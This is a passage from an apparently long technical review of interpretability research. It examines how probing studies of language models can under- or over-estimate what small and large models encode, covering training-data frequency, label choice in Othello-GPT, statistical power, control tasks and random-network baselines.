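| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 4,447 |

Frequency was related to linear encoding at every stage of pretraining examined. A model partway through training had linear encodings for the relations that had already appeared often enough in its data.

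Exposure could therefore explain some differences that researchers attribute to size, mainly in comparisons between model families. Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens and LLaMA-2 models on 2 trillion. A pair of terms that appears 1,000 times in Pythia's data would, at the same rate, appear about 6,700 times in LLaMA-2's, which would take it from below all three thresholds to above them. A researcher who compared Pythia-1B with LLaMA-2-13B might attribute an improvement to the 12 billion extra parameters when more data alone would have produced it.

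Exposure cannot be the whole explanation within the Pythia suite, since every model was trained on the same text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that size may still matter by changing how much exposure a model needs. The smaller OLMo needed 2.2 times as many co-occurrences as the larger one, so a relation whose terms co-occur 3,000 times would pass the larger model's threshold but not the smaller one's. But the 7-billion-parameter OLMo needed 1.8 times as many as GPT-J, which is about the same size. With only three models, it is hard to tell an effect of size from ordinary variation between training runs.

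Merullo and colleagues make no causal claims, and frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. The correlation was only 0.42 for commonsense relations. The finding is even harder to extend to truth and belief, because they have no pair of terms whose co-occurrences could be counted.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with much abusive content. They then trained linear probes on each attention head to detect toxic text. When 4chan made up a quarter of the data, average probe accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher than with none (95 percent confidence interval), and more heads reached high accuracy. This gain is small for such a large change in the data. The model with 4chan text also trained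 on more tokens in total (25.7 billion against 20.1 billion), which may account for part of the gain.

Li and colleagues tested how a feature's frequency in the training data affects superposition, using a toy transformer with a width of 4 that had to represent 12 features. When one group of features was rare, its directions overlapped more with those of the other features, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of the rare group. More data can thus make a feature easier to read without any increase in width, because the feature takes up a larger share of the available space and leaves less for the others.

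### The form in which facts appear

Aspects of the data other than frequency also affect probing results. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model with 124 million parameters on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They used a nearly linear probe to test where in a biography each attribute can be predicted from the model's activations.

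When every person had a single biography with the sentences in the same order, the probe identified the employer with about 2 percent accuracy until just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. Always guessing the most common employer would be right 1.5 percent of the time. The model could recite the biographies, but it had apparently tied the employer to the combination of details that came before it. When each person had five reworded and reordered biographies, the probe could identify the employer almost perfectly right after the person's name. Reordering the same six sentences in five ways, with no rewording, was enough to raise accuracy to 97 percent.

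These models had the same architecture and learned the same facts. A researcher who probed only at the person's name would conclude that the first model lacked knowledge that it could reproduce word for word. A larger model, with 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes over the single biographies, still failed to answer questions about people who were not in its question-and-answer training. Larger models usually train on more varied text, so their better probe results may come partly from training on each fact in more forms.

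### A model trained on programs

Facts about capitals and employers appear in the training text, but a model has to infer many abstract properties. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024; first released in 2023) tests whether a model does this, using Karel, a teaching language in which short programs move a robot around a grid.

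One study trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs, each 6 to 10 operations long. Before each program came five pairs of grids that showed the world before and after the program ran, but the text never included the states in between. After training, the model received new pairs of grids and had to write a program that turned each first grid into the second. It succeeded 92.4 percent of the time.

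While the model wrote programs, Jin and Rinard probed its activations for the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They call the geometric mean of the three probe accuracies "semantic content". During the first half of training, the model's programs were repetitive and only about 10 percent were correct. In the third quarter, it learned to write varied programs, but the share that were correct rose only to 25 percent, and semantic content reached its lowest point. In the final quarter, semantic content climbed and the share of correct programs rose above 90 percent.

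Over the second half of training, the semantic content measured by a linear probe explained 90 percent of the variance in the model's accuracy. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because it rests on about ten points, since Jin and Rinard took a snapshot every 4,000 steps in a run of roughly 76,000. Also, any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate strongly.

Jin and Rinard's test of the probe is stronger evidence. The activations might have held only a list of the operations so far, from which the probe had learned to work out the robot's state. If so, a probe should learn a different set of meanings for the same operations just as easily. They kept the programs and activations, changed what the operations meant, recomputed the robot's states and trained new probes to predict them. In one version they swapped left and right turns, and in another they reassigned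 all five operations, so that "turn right", for example, meant "move".

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All operations reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the original meanings, so the activations must contain more than a list of operations. The gap between the original and altered meanings was smallest for the most powerful probe, which can evidently do much of the interpreting itself. The control also revealed misleadingly high scores early in training. At one point the model wrote the same program for every prompt, leaving so little to predict that probes scored well, and equally well with left and right swapped.

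Memorization of the training data cannot explain the result either. No training program was shorter than six operations, so the model had never seen the outcome of a program's first five steps. The strongest probe still recovered the robot's direction after those steps 87 to 89 percent of the time. Like the model trained on Othello moves, this one had learned to track a world that its training text describes only indirectly. Jin and Rinard tested only one model size, so their experiment shows that 350 million parameters are enough for this task, but not whether 10 million would be.

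### From narrow models to general-purpose ones

These models could devote all their capacity to one small domain. Pythia-70M is twice as wide as the truth model of Ravfogel and colleagues, but it also has to predict novels, source code and legal documents. If a model trained on one small domain encodes a property, then a network of that size can encode it. Whether a general-purpose model of the same size will encode it depends on what else the model has to learn.

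The news data allow a rough estimate of how much a model might gain by tracking truth. In the toy data, knowing whether the first statement is true saves 0.08 bits in predicting the second. At the rates Ravfogel and colleagues measured in news articles, knowing whether one event is false provides only about 0.0003 bits about whether another is, nearly 300 times less. The true benefit could be much larger, because a model can gather evidence from many sentences and some kinds of text surely contain more clustered falsehoods than news does. Still, a small model probably has many better uses for its capacity, such as learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. Once a larger model has captured most of those gains, tracking truth becomes a more worthwhile use of its capacity.

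On this account, a small general-purpose model might lack a linear truth encoding even though its architecture could easily support one. An experiment could test this by mixing increasing amounts of unrelated text into the toy data while keeping the number of true and false examples the same. If the encoding disappeared at a width of 256 but not at 1,024, competition for capacity would be the likely cause. If longer training restored it at 256, the narrow model would only have needed more time.

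## How tests can miss what a small model encodes

A probe could miss a linear encoding of truth even if a small general-purpose model had learned one, because any one of the labels, the layer, the sample size or the fitting method can hide it. The best-documented example of a missed encoding involves a model with about 25 million parameters, which researchers first probed with the wrong labels.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

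In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and a width of 512, the same width as Pythia-70M, on 20 million random but legal games. The model received each game as a list of moves such as "E3", without the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. A second model, trained on games that never opened with C5, had an error rate of 0.02 percent, so memorisation cannot explain the result.

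A model that predicts legal moves this well presumably has to work out where the discs are. The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 percent on an untrained copy of the model. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7 percent wrong at its best layer, against about 26 percent on the untrained copy. The researchers concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not use a simple linear form.

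In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained weights and changed only the labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Lowest accuracy at any layer | Highest accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained model | 33.9% | 37.0% |
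| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The model stores whether a disc is "mine" (m = +1) or "yours" (m = −1) along a direction. If c is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, the disc's colour is m × c, where +1 means black. Because c flips after every move, black discs are "mine" about half the time, so the average activation is nearly the same for black and white discs. Only a non-linear probe can therefore recover the colour, as with the earlier label that depended on whether two entries match.

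The failed linear probe had still learned something. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of the rest would score about 75 percent. The linear probe scored almost exactly that. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reached 80 percent from the move list alone, using only who placed each disc and ignoring all later colour changes.

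Storing discs as "mine" and "yours" suits the game because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. To test whether the model uses this encoding, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for one square to the activations at every layer. They compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.72 to 0.10. The first study's linear probes had therefore missed a linear encoding that the model uses to predict moves.

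The encoding also appears in much smaller models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that probes on the first layer did about equally well in Othello models with one, four and eight layers. The one-layer model predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time, but it did not use the linear encoding of the board to choose them. A model with four layers and a single attention head did use it. Reducing the number of layers had more effect on the model's use of the encoding than on a probe's ability to find it.

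It is easy to make the same mistake with language. Imagine a dataset of conversations between Anna and Ben in which the label is whether Anna believes a claim. A model might instead encode whether the person now speaking believes it. If Anna and Ben always disagree and speak equally often, the two labels match half the time, and a linear probe for Anna's belief would score near chance. If a larger model had room to encode both, a probe trained on the same labels would fail on the smaller model and succeed on the larger one. The right label is also harder to find than in Othello, because there are few sensible ways to describe a disc but nobody can list all the ways to describe a belief. One clue, present in the first Othello study, is a non-linear probe scoring over 20 points higher than a linear one. In that case, the label may be a product of simpler features that the model encodes linearly.

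### Layers, tokens and training examples

Even with the right labels, a probe can miss a property if it is applied to the wrong layer. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The language and tense of a sentence were already easy to read in early layers, while truth and subjectivity were easiest to read in the middle ones. A researcher who picked a layer by checking that a simple property was readable there could probe for truth too early in the model.

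Probing results also depend on which tokens the probe reads. Truth probes often use only the final token, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that averaging the activations over all tokens worked better for probes that judged how informative a written solution was, in models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. The final token can draw on the whole text, but a small model may not gather everything there.

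A probe trained on narrow data can also miss an encoding. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to read the logarithm of a number from Mistral-7B's activations, using numbers in ordinary notation, such as 580, and scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10². Probes trained on one notation explained only 56 or 34 percent of the variance in the other, depending on which notation they were trained on. A probe trained on both explained over 99.8 percent, so one linear readout works for both notations, but training on either notation alone didn't find it. Similarly, if a truth probe trained on statements about cities fails on statements about animals, the model may still have a common truth direction that a probe would find only if it were trained on both.

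The number of training examples matters most when the signal is faint. Suppose a property shifts the average activation by δ, measured in units of the noise in a single dimension, and the noise is independent across all d dimensions. A mass-mean probe trained on n examples, half from each class, has an expected accuracy of about

Φ( δ² / (2√(δ² + 4d/n)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 4d/n comes from random error in the two class averages. At a width of 512 this gives:

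| Training examples | Clear signal (δ = 1) | Faint signal (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 51% |
| 1,600 | 63% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 57% |
| Unlimited | 69% | 60% |

At a width of 4,096, the clear signal would give only 56 percent accuracy with 1,600 examples, so a shortage of training data can explain failures on small models only if their signal is weaker. Real activations are less tidy than this calculation assumes, but a researcher can check for a shortage by plotting accuracy against the number of training examples. If accuracy is still rising at the largest number, the probe's failure is little evidence that the model doesn't encode the property.

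### How many test items a negative result needs

An accuracy of 54 or 55 percent is easy to miss in a small test set. With 200 balanced test items and no signal, a probe's accuracy varies around 50 percent with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points

To be significant at the usual 5 percent level (two-sided), the probe has to score about 57 percent. A probe whose true accuracy is 55 percent will usually fall short of that. The chance that a test detects a real effect is its power, and researchers conventionally aim for 80 percent. The number of items this takes for a true accuracy p is

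n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

| True accuracy | Power with 200 test items | Items needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 8% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | 29% | about 780 |
| 60% | 81% | about 190 |
| 70% | over 99% | about 50 |

Low power can also create an apparent size threshold. Suppose the true accuracy is 55 percent on a small model and 60 percent on a large one, and a study tests each on 200 items. If the errors are independent, there is a 58 percent chance that only the large model's result will be significant. A reader would probably conclude that the property emerges between the two sizes, when the real difference is five points. Testing that difference directly takes about 1,500 items per model, or fewer if both models get the same items and tend to fail on the same ones.

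Searching for the best layer has the opposite effect, because it inflates accuracy. If a model has 24 layers with no signal in any of them, the best of 24 independent scores on 200 items will be about 57 percent on average. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but still large enough to matter. The usual solution is to choose the layer on one set of items and report its accuracy on another. Repeatedly reshuffling the same few hundred sentences into training and test sets helps little, because each split reuses the same sentences.

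### Two linear methods that disagree

Even with good labels and plenty of data, two linear methods can give different answers. Valer and colleagues compared two of them on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each method takes the model's activation for a sentence alone, such as "Yesterday, we watched a movie", and uses a linear map to predict how the model would answer a question about that sentence, such as what tense it is in.

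The older method, linear relational embedding, uses a few example sentences to calculate how the activation that produces the answer changes when the sentence's activation changes slightly. It then averages these local slopes into a single linear map. The newer method uses thousands of sentences to fit weights that bring its predicted answer probabilities as close as possible to the model's. If the model's computation is nonlinear, the average of a few local slopes may differ greatly from the linear map that best fits all the data.

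Both methods detected truth in both models. Only the newer method detected tense, with an F1 score of about 0.9 or higher on each model (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of real cases found, and 1 is perfect). The newer method scored 0.98 on Llama and 0.62 on Gemma when detecting the language of the sentence, while the older method failed again. A researcher who used only the older method would have concluded that neither model encodes tense in a linearly readable way. Merullo and colleagues' thresholds for how often a fact must appear in training data also rest on maps of the older kind, so a different method might produce different ones.

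The comparison between the older and newer methods is imperfect. The older method needed a different prompt, and with it the models sometimes gave the same answer to almost everything. Its results also depended heavily on a scaling factor chosen by the researcher, and it was so slow that Valer and colleagues ran it only at middle layers. The newer method can miss distinctions that a model encodes, because it can only recover those that appear in the model's answers. It scored no better than a random baseline on subjectivity in Gemma, but Gemma gave nearly the same answer probabilities for every sentence, which left almost nothing to predict.

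Changing the answer options in the question about truth from "True/False" to "Valid/Invalid" or "Yes/No" substantially shifted results for Gemma, the smaller model, especially in early layers, but hardly changed results for Llama. The two models come from different families, so size may not be the reason. Still, a study that used only one phrasing could have found a difference between these models that another phrasing would have reduced.

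### Why a stronger probe is not a free remedy

A non-linear probe would have kept the first Othello study from wrongly concluding that the model did not encode the board, but more flexible probes need more data. In Lee and Kondor's experiment on subject-verb agreement, each probe received 60 scores that simpler probes had computed from the two words. A full quadratic probe, which has a separate weight for every pair of inputs, has 1,891 weights to fit. Their low-rank version, which multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, has fewer than 200.

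| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Low-rank quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

These are AUROC scores on test data. On its training data, the full quadratic probe scored at least 0.995 on every model, so it had largely fitted noise. It scored lower than the low-rank probe on test data, even though it can represent everything the low-rank probe can. A full quadratic probe applied directly to the activations would need about 132,000 weights at a width of 512 and about 13 million at a width of 5,120.

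The other drawback is that a strong probe can succeed by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a test for this. It pairs a real task, such as labelling each word's part of speech, with a control task in which every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model cannot have encoded these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. A probe that scores 95 percent on the real task and 60 percent on the control has a selectivity of 35 points. A probe that scores 97 and 90 has a selectivity of only 7 points, so its result is weaker evidence about the model despite the higher accuracy.

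Properties of whole sentences need a different control, because the same sentence rarely appears twice. He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, replaced each sentence's activation with a fixed random vector and trained the same probe on those. They then corrected the original score:

corrected score = score × (1 + (0.5 − control score) / 0.5)

If the probe scores 0.80 on real activations and 0.60 on random vectors, the corrected score is 0.64. The correction can make a weak signal look like a negative result. A score of 0.58 with a control score of 0.55 becomes 0.52, although the probe did slightly better on real activations than on random vectors. Researchers studying small models should report both the uncorrected and corrected scores.

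Selectivity tends to favour simple probes. If small models encode properties in more complicated ways than large ones, the most selective probe would be the one most likely to miss a property in a small model. The 2020 paper *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* takes the opposite position from Hewitt and Liang and recommends the best-performing probe, however complex. In Jin and Rinard's experiment with robot programs, a probe of intermediate strength, with one hidden layer, was the most informative by their control, because it showed the widest gap in performance between the real meanings and the fully reassigned ones.

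Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to avoid choosing a single level of complexity in advance. They were concerned that accuracy often hardly distinguishes trained models from untrained ones. Their alternative measures how many bits it takes to send someone the labels if both sides already have the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train a probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. With K possible labels and blocks that end at items t₁, t₂ and so on, the total is

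L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ items. The total depends on how quickly the probe learns as well as on how good it eventually becomes. Take 800 true-or-false labels sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400:

| | Bits per label, block by block | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 800 bits |
| Model A | 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 360 bits |
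| Model B | 1, 1, 0.8, 0.3 | 480 bits |

In this invented example, the final probes have equal losses, but the probe on model B needs more training examples to find the encoding. With only 100 examples, a researcher would have reported a positive result for model A and a negative one for model B. Description length would help in comparisons across model sizes because it can show that a property is harder to extract from a small model without implying that the property is absent. The result still depends on which probes the researcher allows, and an overconfident probe on a wide model can use more than one bit per label.

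### When the model's own answers miss the property

Prompting a model avoids the problems of probing but can miss what the model encodes. He et al. tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of sentences in which one was ungrammatical. On syntax, probes scored 97 percent, while the same models scored 56.1 percent when prompted to pick the better sentence.

In their number study, Yuchi and colleagues examined such a gap in more detail. They asked seven open models which of two numbers is larger when one is in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². The models answered perfectly when both numbers were in the same notation. For mixed pairs, the researchers trained a logistic probe on the activation at the end of 8,000 questions and tested it on 1,600 others. They also fine-tuned the models on the same training pairs to give the right answer.

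| Model | Answers after one worked example | Answers after fine-tuning | Probe on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 96.2% | 98.9% |

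Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always named the second number, which was also the correct one in the worked example. When the numbers in the example were swapped, Llama-2 always named the first. Judged by their answers alone, both models seem unable to compare the numbers. More worked examples improved every model's answers.

The probes score an average of 39 points higher than the models' answers, but each probe was trained on 8,000 labelled pairs, while the prompt included only one. Fine-tuning the models on the same pairs reduces the average gap to 5 points, and Llama-3.1's answers then score higher than its probe. Much of the original gap therefore reflects how little information the prompt contained about the task.

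It is also unclear whether the model or the probe makes the comparison. If the final activation contains the logarithms of both numbers, a linear probe can subtract one from the other. Yuchi and colleagues checked this with numbers so close together that the estimated magnitudes were too imprecise to rank them. In four of the seven models, the comparison probe still did much better than the estimated magnitudes, so those models probably do compare the numbers. For the other three, the probe may be doing the subtraction. In either case, the activations contain information that the models' answers don't show.

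Li, Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in smaller models, on a more abstract task. Llama-3-8B wrote solutions to mathematics and science problems, and a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, scored them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logic and factual accuracy. The researchers then tried to predict whether each score was high (4 or 5) or low, either by prompting a smaller model or by training a probe on its activations. They call the second approach Representation-as-a-Judge. Averaged over five qualities and three benchmarks, the F1 scores, in percent, were:

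| Model | Prompting | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52 | 78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46 | 78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58 | 78 |

The largest model looks best when models are tested by prompting, but a model with 0.6 billion parameters does as well as one with 8 billion when they are tested by probing. Individual test sets contained only 17 to 142 items, but the sampling error on each average is about two points, so probing's advantage over prompting is too large to be due to chance.

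It is less clear what the probes detected. The researchers' baselines were weak. RoBERTa, an older language model that they trained on the same examples, averaged 45, the same score as always answering "low". They did not report how well simple features of the text, such as its length, predict the scores. They also searched over many combinations of layers, pooling methods and classifiers, which tends to favour settings that score well by chance when examples are few. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B's probes on one mathematics benchmark and tested them on the other, the average fell from 80 to 46. The probes may have relied on cues specific to each benchmark, or, like the number probes, they may have needed more varied training data. The results show that prompting underestimates what small models encode about these solutions, but not that the models encode a general notion of quality.

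### A checklist for a credible negative result

Few studies could take every step below, but each one rules out a way that a small model could encode a property and still fail the test.

- Run the same procedure on a property that the small model is known to encode, and on artificial data with a planted signal of the size that matters. If the probe misses these, its failure on the abstract property means nothing.
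- Check that the small model knows the facts on which the labels depend.
- Try other ways of labelling the property, such as relative to the current speaker. A large gap between linear and non-linear probes is a reason to keep looking for better labels.
- Probe every layer, several token positions and an average over all tokens. Choose among them on separate data.
- Train on varied examples, and plot accuracy against the number of examples to see whether it has levelled off.
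- Decide in advance what accuracy would count as a meaningful signal, and use enough test items to detect it. For 55 percent, that is about 780.
- Report a confidence interval. An accuracy of 50 percent on 780 items comes with an interval of roughly 46.5 to 53.5 percent, which makes a true accuracy of 55 percent unlikely. With 200 items, the interval runs from 43 to 57 percent and excludes very little.
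- Fit at least two linear probes by different methods, plus one modest non-linear probe, and report a control score for each.
- When claiming that a larger model succeeds where a smaller one fails, test the difference between their scores, using the same items for both.
- Claim only what the test covered. Before anyone says that a model lacks the property altogether, non-linear probes and interventions also have to come up empty.

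## How a larger model can score higher without encoding more

A larger model's high score can also mislead. Larger models are usually wider, so they give the probe more inputs, which can raise the score even if the model has learned nothing about the property.

### More inputs for the probe

A probe on Pythia-12B has ten times as many inputs as one on Pythia-70M, which makes it easier to fit noise. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear classifier can usually separate randomly labelled points when there are fewer than about two points per input. With 1,600 training sentences, this happens once the model's width, which is the number of inputs to the probe, exceeds about 800. A probe could therefore fit 1,600 shuffled labels perfectly about 6 percent of the time on Pythia-160M (width 768) and practically always on Pythia-410M (width 1,024). A researcher who looked only at training accuracy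 might conclude that a property emerges between these sizes when the probe had only fit noise. Testing the probe on held-out sentences would reveal the error.

Held-out scores can still rise with width, however. An untrained language model starts with a random vector for each word. Suppose a collection of texts uses 10,000 different words equally often, and the target is a fixed number for each word, such as its length in letters. A linear probe with d inputs has d weights to adjust. With plentiful data, it explains on average d/10,000 of the target's variance (this share is called R²):

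| Width | Pythia models with this width | Average R² from random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 70M | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | 410M | 0.10 |
| 2,048 | 1B, 1.4B | 0.20 |
| 5,120 | 12B | 0.51 |

Each random vector identifies a word, so the probe can memorise facts about individual words, and a wider vector lets it do this for more of them. Holding out test sentences does not lower the scores, because those sentences contain new occurrences of the same words. Memorisation alone makes the largest model's score ten times the smallest model's.

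### Reading times and brain scans

Research on human reading offers a large test of this effect. Several studies had found that activations from larger models better predict how long people spend on each word and how their brains respond. Some researchers saw this as evidence that the models process language somewhat as people do. An influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues had compared trained models with untrained copies, but for models of the GPT type it stopped at 1.6 billion parameters and did not report how the difference changed with size. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2026), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, extended the comparison to 66 billion parameters, using five datasets:

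| Dataset | Measurement | People | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | Self-paced reading times | 181 | 10 stories |
| Dundee | Eye movements | 10 | 67 newspaper articles |
| Provo | Eye movements | 84 | 55 short passages |
| Natural Stories fMRI | Brain scans while listening | 78 | The same 10 stories |
| Pereira fMRI | Brain scans while reading | 9 | 168 passages |

They began with 25 trained models from five families, with widths from 768 to 9,216. For each model, they fitted a linear regression from the final layer's activations to the human data and measured how well its predictions correlated with held-out data. They then subtracted the correlation that simple predictors, such as a word's position in its sentence, achieve alone. These scores rose significantly with parameter count on three datasets (Natural Stories reading times, Provo and Pereira) but showed no significant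 trend on the other two.

Next, they compared seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, before and after training, at four depths in each model. Even without training, larger models also scored higher, at every depth on four of the five datasets. Training generally raised scores further, but by less in larger models. This decline was significant in 14 of the 20 combinations of dataset and depth, and in the other six the gain also shrank, though not significantly. On Provo and both fMRI datasets, the gain from training fell to about zero at a few billion parameters.

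The researchers also gave random weights to the 25 models from the first experiment, the largest of which has 66 billion parameters. The untrained models' scores again rose with size on most datasets, and the contribution of training again approached zero on the same three datasets. The Pythia results also held when the researchers measured R² instead of correlation, and when they used ridge regression, which penalises large regression weights.

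Lin and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in raw scores to the number of inputs and to reservoir computing, in which engineers train only a linear readout of a large, random, untrained network. The network mixes recent inputs in many ways, and some of those mixtures are useful. The name-tag effect probably also contributes. Word length and frequency strongly affect reading times, but the regressions did not include them as simple predictors, so the activations' scores include the effects of length and frequency. Many people also read the same texts, so the held-out data probably include words for which the training data already had other readers' times.

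The decline in training's contribution is convincing as a general pattern, but the significance test overstates its certainty. The test treats the 20 combinations as independent, although they come from the same seven models and five datasets. The Pereira results are the hardest to interpret because each regression had about 200 to 300 training sentences but at least 512 inputs. Many different fits could therefore match the training data exactly, and the held-out score depended partly on which one the method produced.

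Training can also add information even when its measured contribution is zero. A trained model might discard details of wording that a random network preserves and encode something more abstract instead. The two could then predict reading times equally well for different reasons. A regression on both sets of activations together would have tested this, but the researchers only subtracted one score from the other.

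### How far this applies to semantic labels

Reading time is only partly comparable to a label such as "true" or "grammatical". It is a noisy human measurement, and an untrained network can pick up much of what predicts it from the surface of the text. There is also no reason to expect a better language model to predict it better. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may process language less like people do, which would lower their scores without their losing information about the text. That explanation doesn't apply to truth, because a statement's truth doesn't depend on how people read it.

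Probes can also recover little about truth from untrained models when the dataset is well built. In the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B described earlier, truth probes scored close to chance with random weights and perfectly with trained ones, so width alone can hardly explain the trained model's score. Width is a greater concern for properties that individual words suggest, such as topic or sentiment.

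*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with a formal test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found apparent brain responses. In the version for language models, the researcher gives the network B different sets of random weights, trains a probe on each, and calculates

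p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The paper applied the test to BERT, an older language model with about 110 million parameters. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not score significantly higher than probes on the random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers scored significantly higher than those on the random networks.

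This doesn't show that BERT fails to encode sentiment. The probes read an average over all tokens, which preserves some information about which words appeared, even in a random network, and words such as "awful" strongly suggest a bad review. A better test would use reviews whose sentiment depends on how the words combine. On ordinary reviews, a larger model could easily score higher because its average retains more information about the words, even if it represents sentiment no better.

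### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Untrained networks show how much a probe can learn from an architecture with random weights. Pranjal Garg proposes a baseline that needs no network at all. Let T be the property, I the full input and O a simpler description of that input, such as the letter sequences in a name. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling is the best it could reach from I:

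floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance of T that remains for someone who knows O. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg first tested the method on small transformers that learned to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. In this task, the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When Garg changed the data so that the studies revealed less about the target, the probe's R² on the largest model fell from 0.64 to 0.40, as if the model's encoding had broken down. But the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of headroom recovered therefore barely changed:

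before: U = (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78

after: U = (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82

For ordinary text, nobody knows the true ceiling, so Garg sets it to 1, the highest possible value. If the true ceiling is lower, a positive U will be too low. The floor is also an estimate, and a better predictor using the same simple description would raise it and reduce U.

Models of every size receive the same input and therefore share the same floor and ceiling. Calculating U never changes which model scores higher, but it can show that neither score is above the floor, or that there was little room for improvement. For example, in 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes to infer a user's age group from the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, using conversations that chatbots had written to reveal the user's age. The probes reached 98 percent accuracy, but Garg got the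 same accuracy from a classifier that uses only short sequences of words and letters in the conversations. A larger model could hardly score higher on these conversations, whatever it encoded about users.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) is a good case for testing whether an improvement with size survives such checks. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines through language models, then trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of each name to predict its latitude and longitude, or its date. Scores rose with size in both the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Non-linear probes did little better, which suggests that the information is linearly accessible. The Llama-2 models also scored well above the Pythia models, which Gurnee and Tegmark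 attribute to Llama-2's much larger training data.

Scores were lowest for places in New York City, but the 70-billion-parameter model had its largest relative advantage there. The researchers took this as a hint that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities.

Garg calculated a floor for each dataset from the sequences of two to four letters in the names, using the same training and test items:

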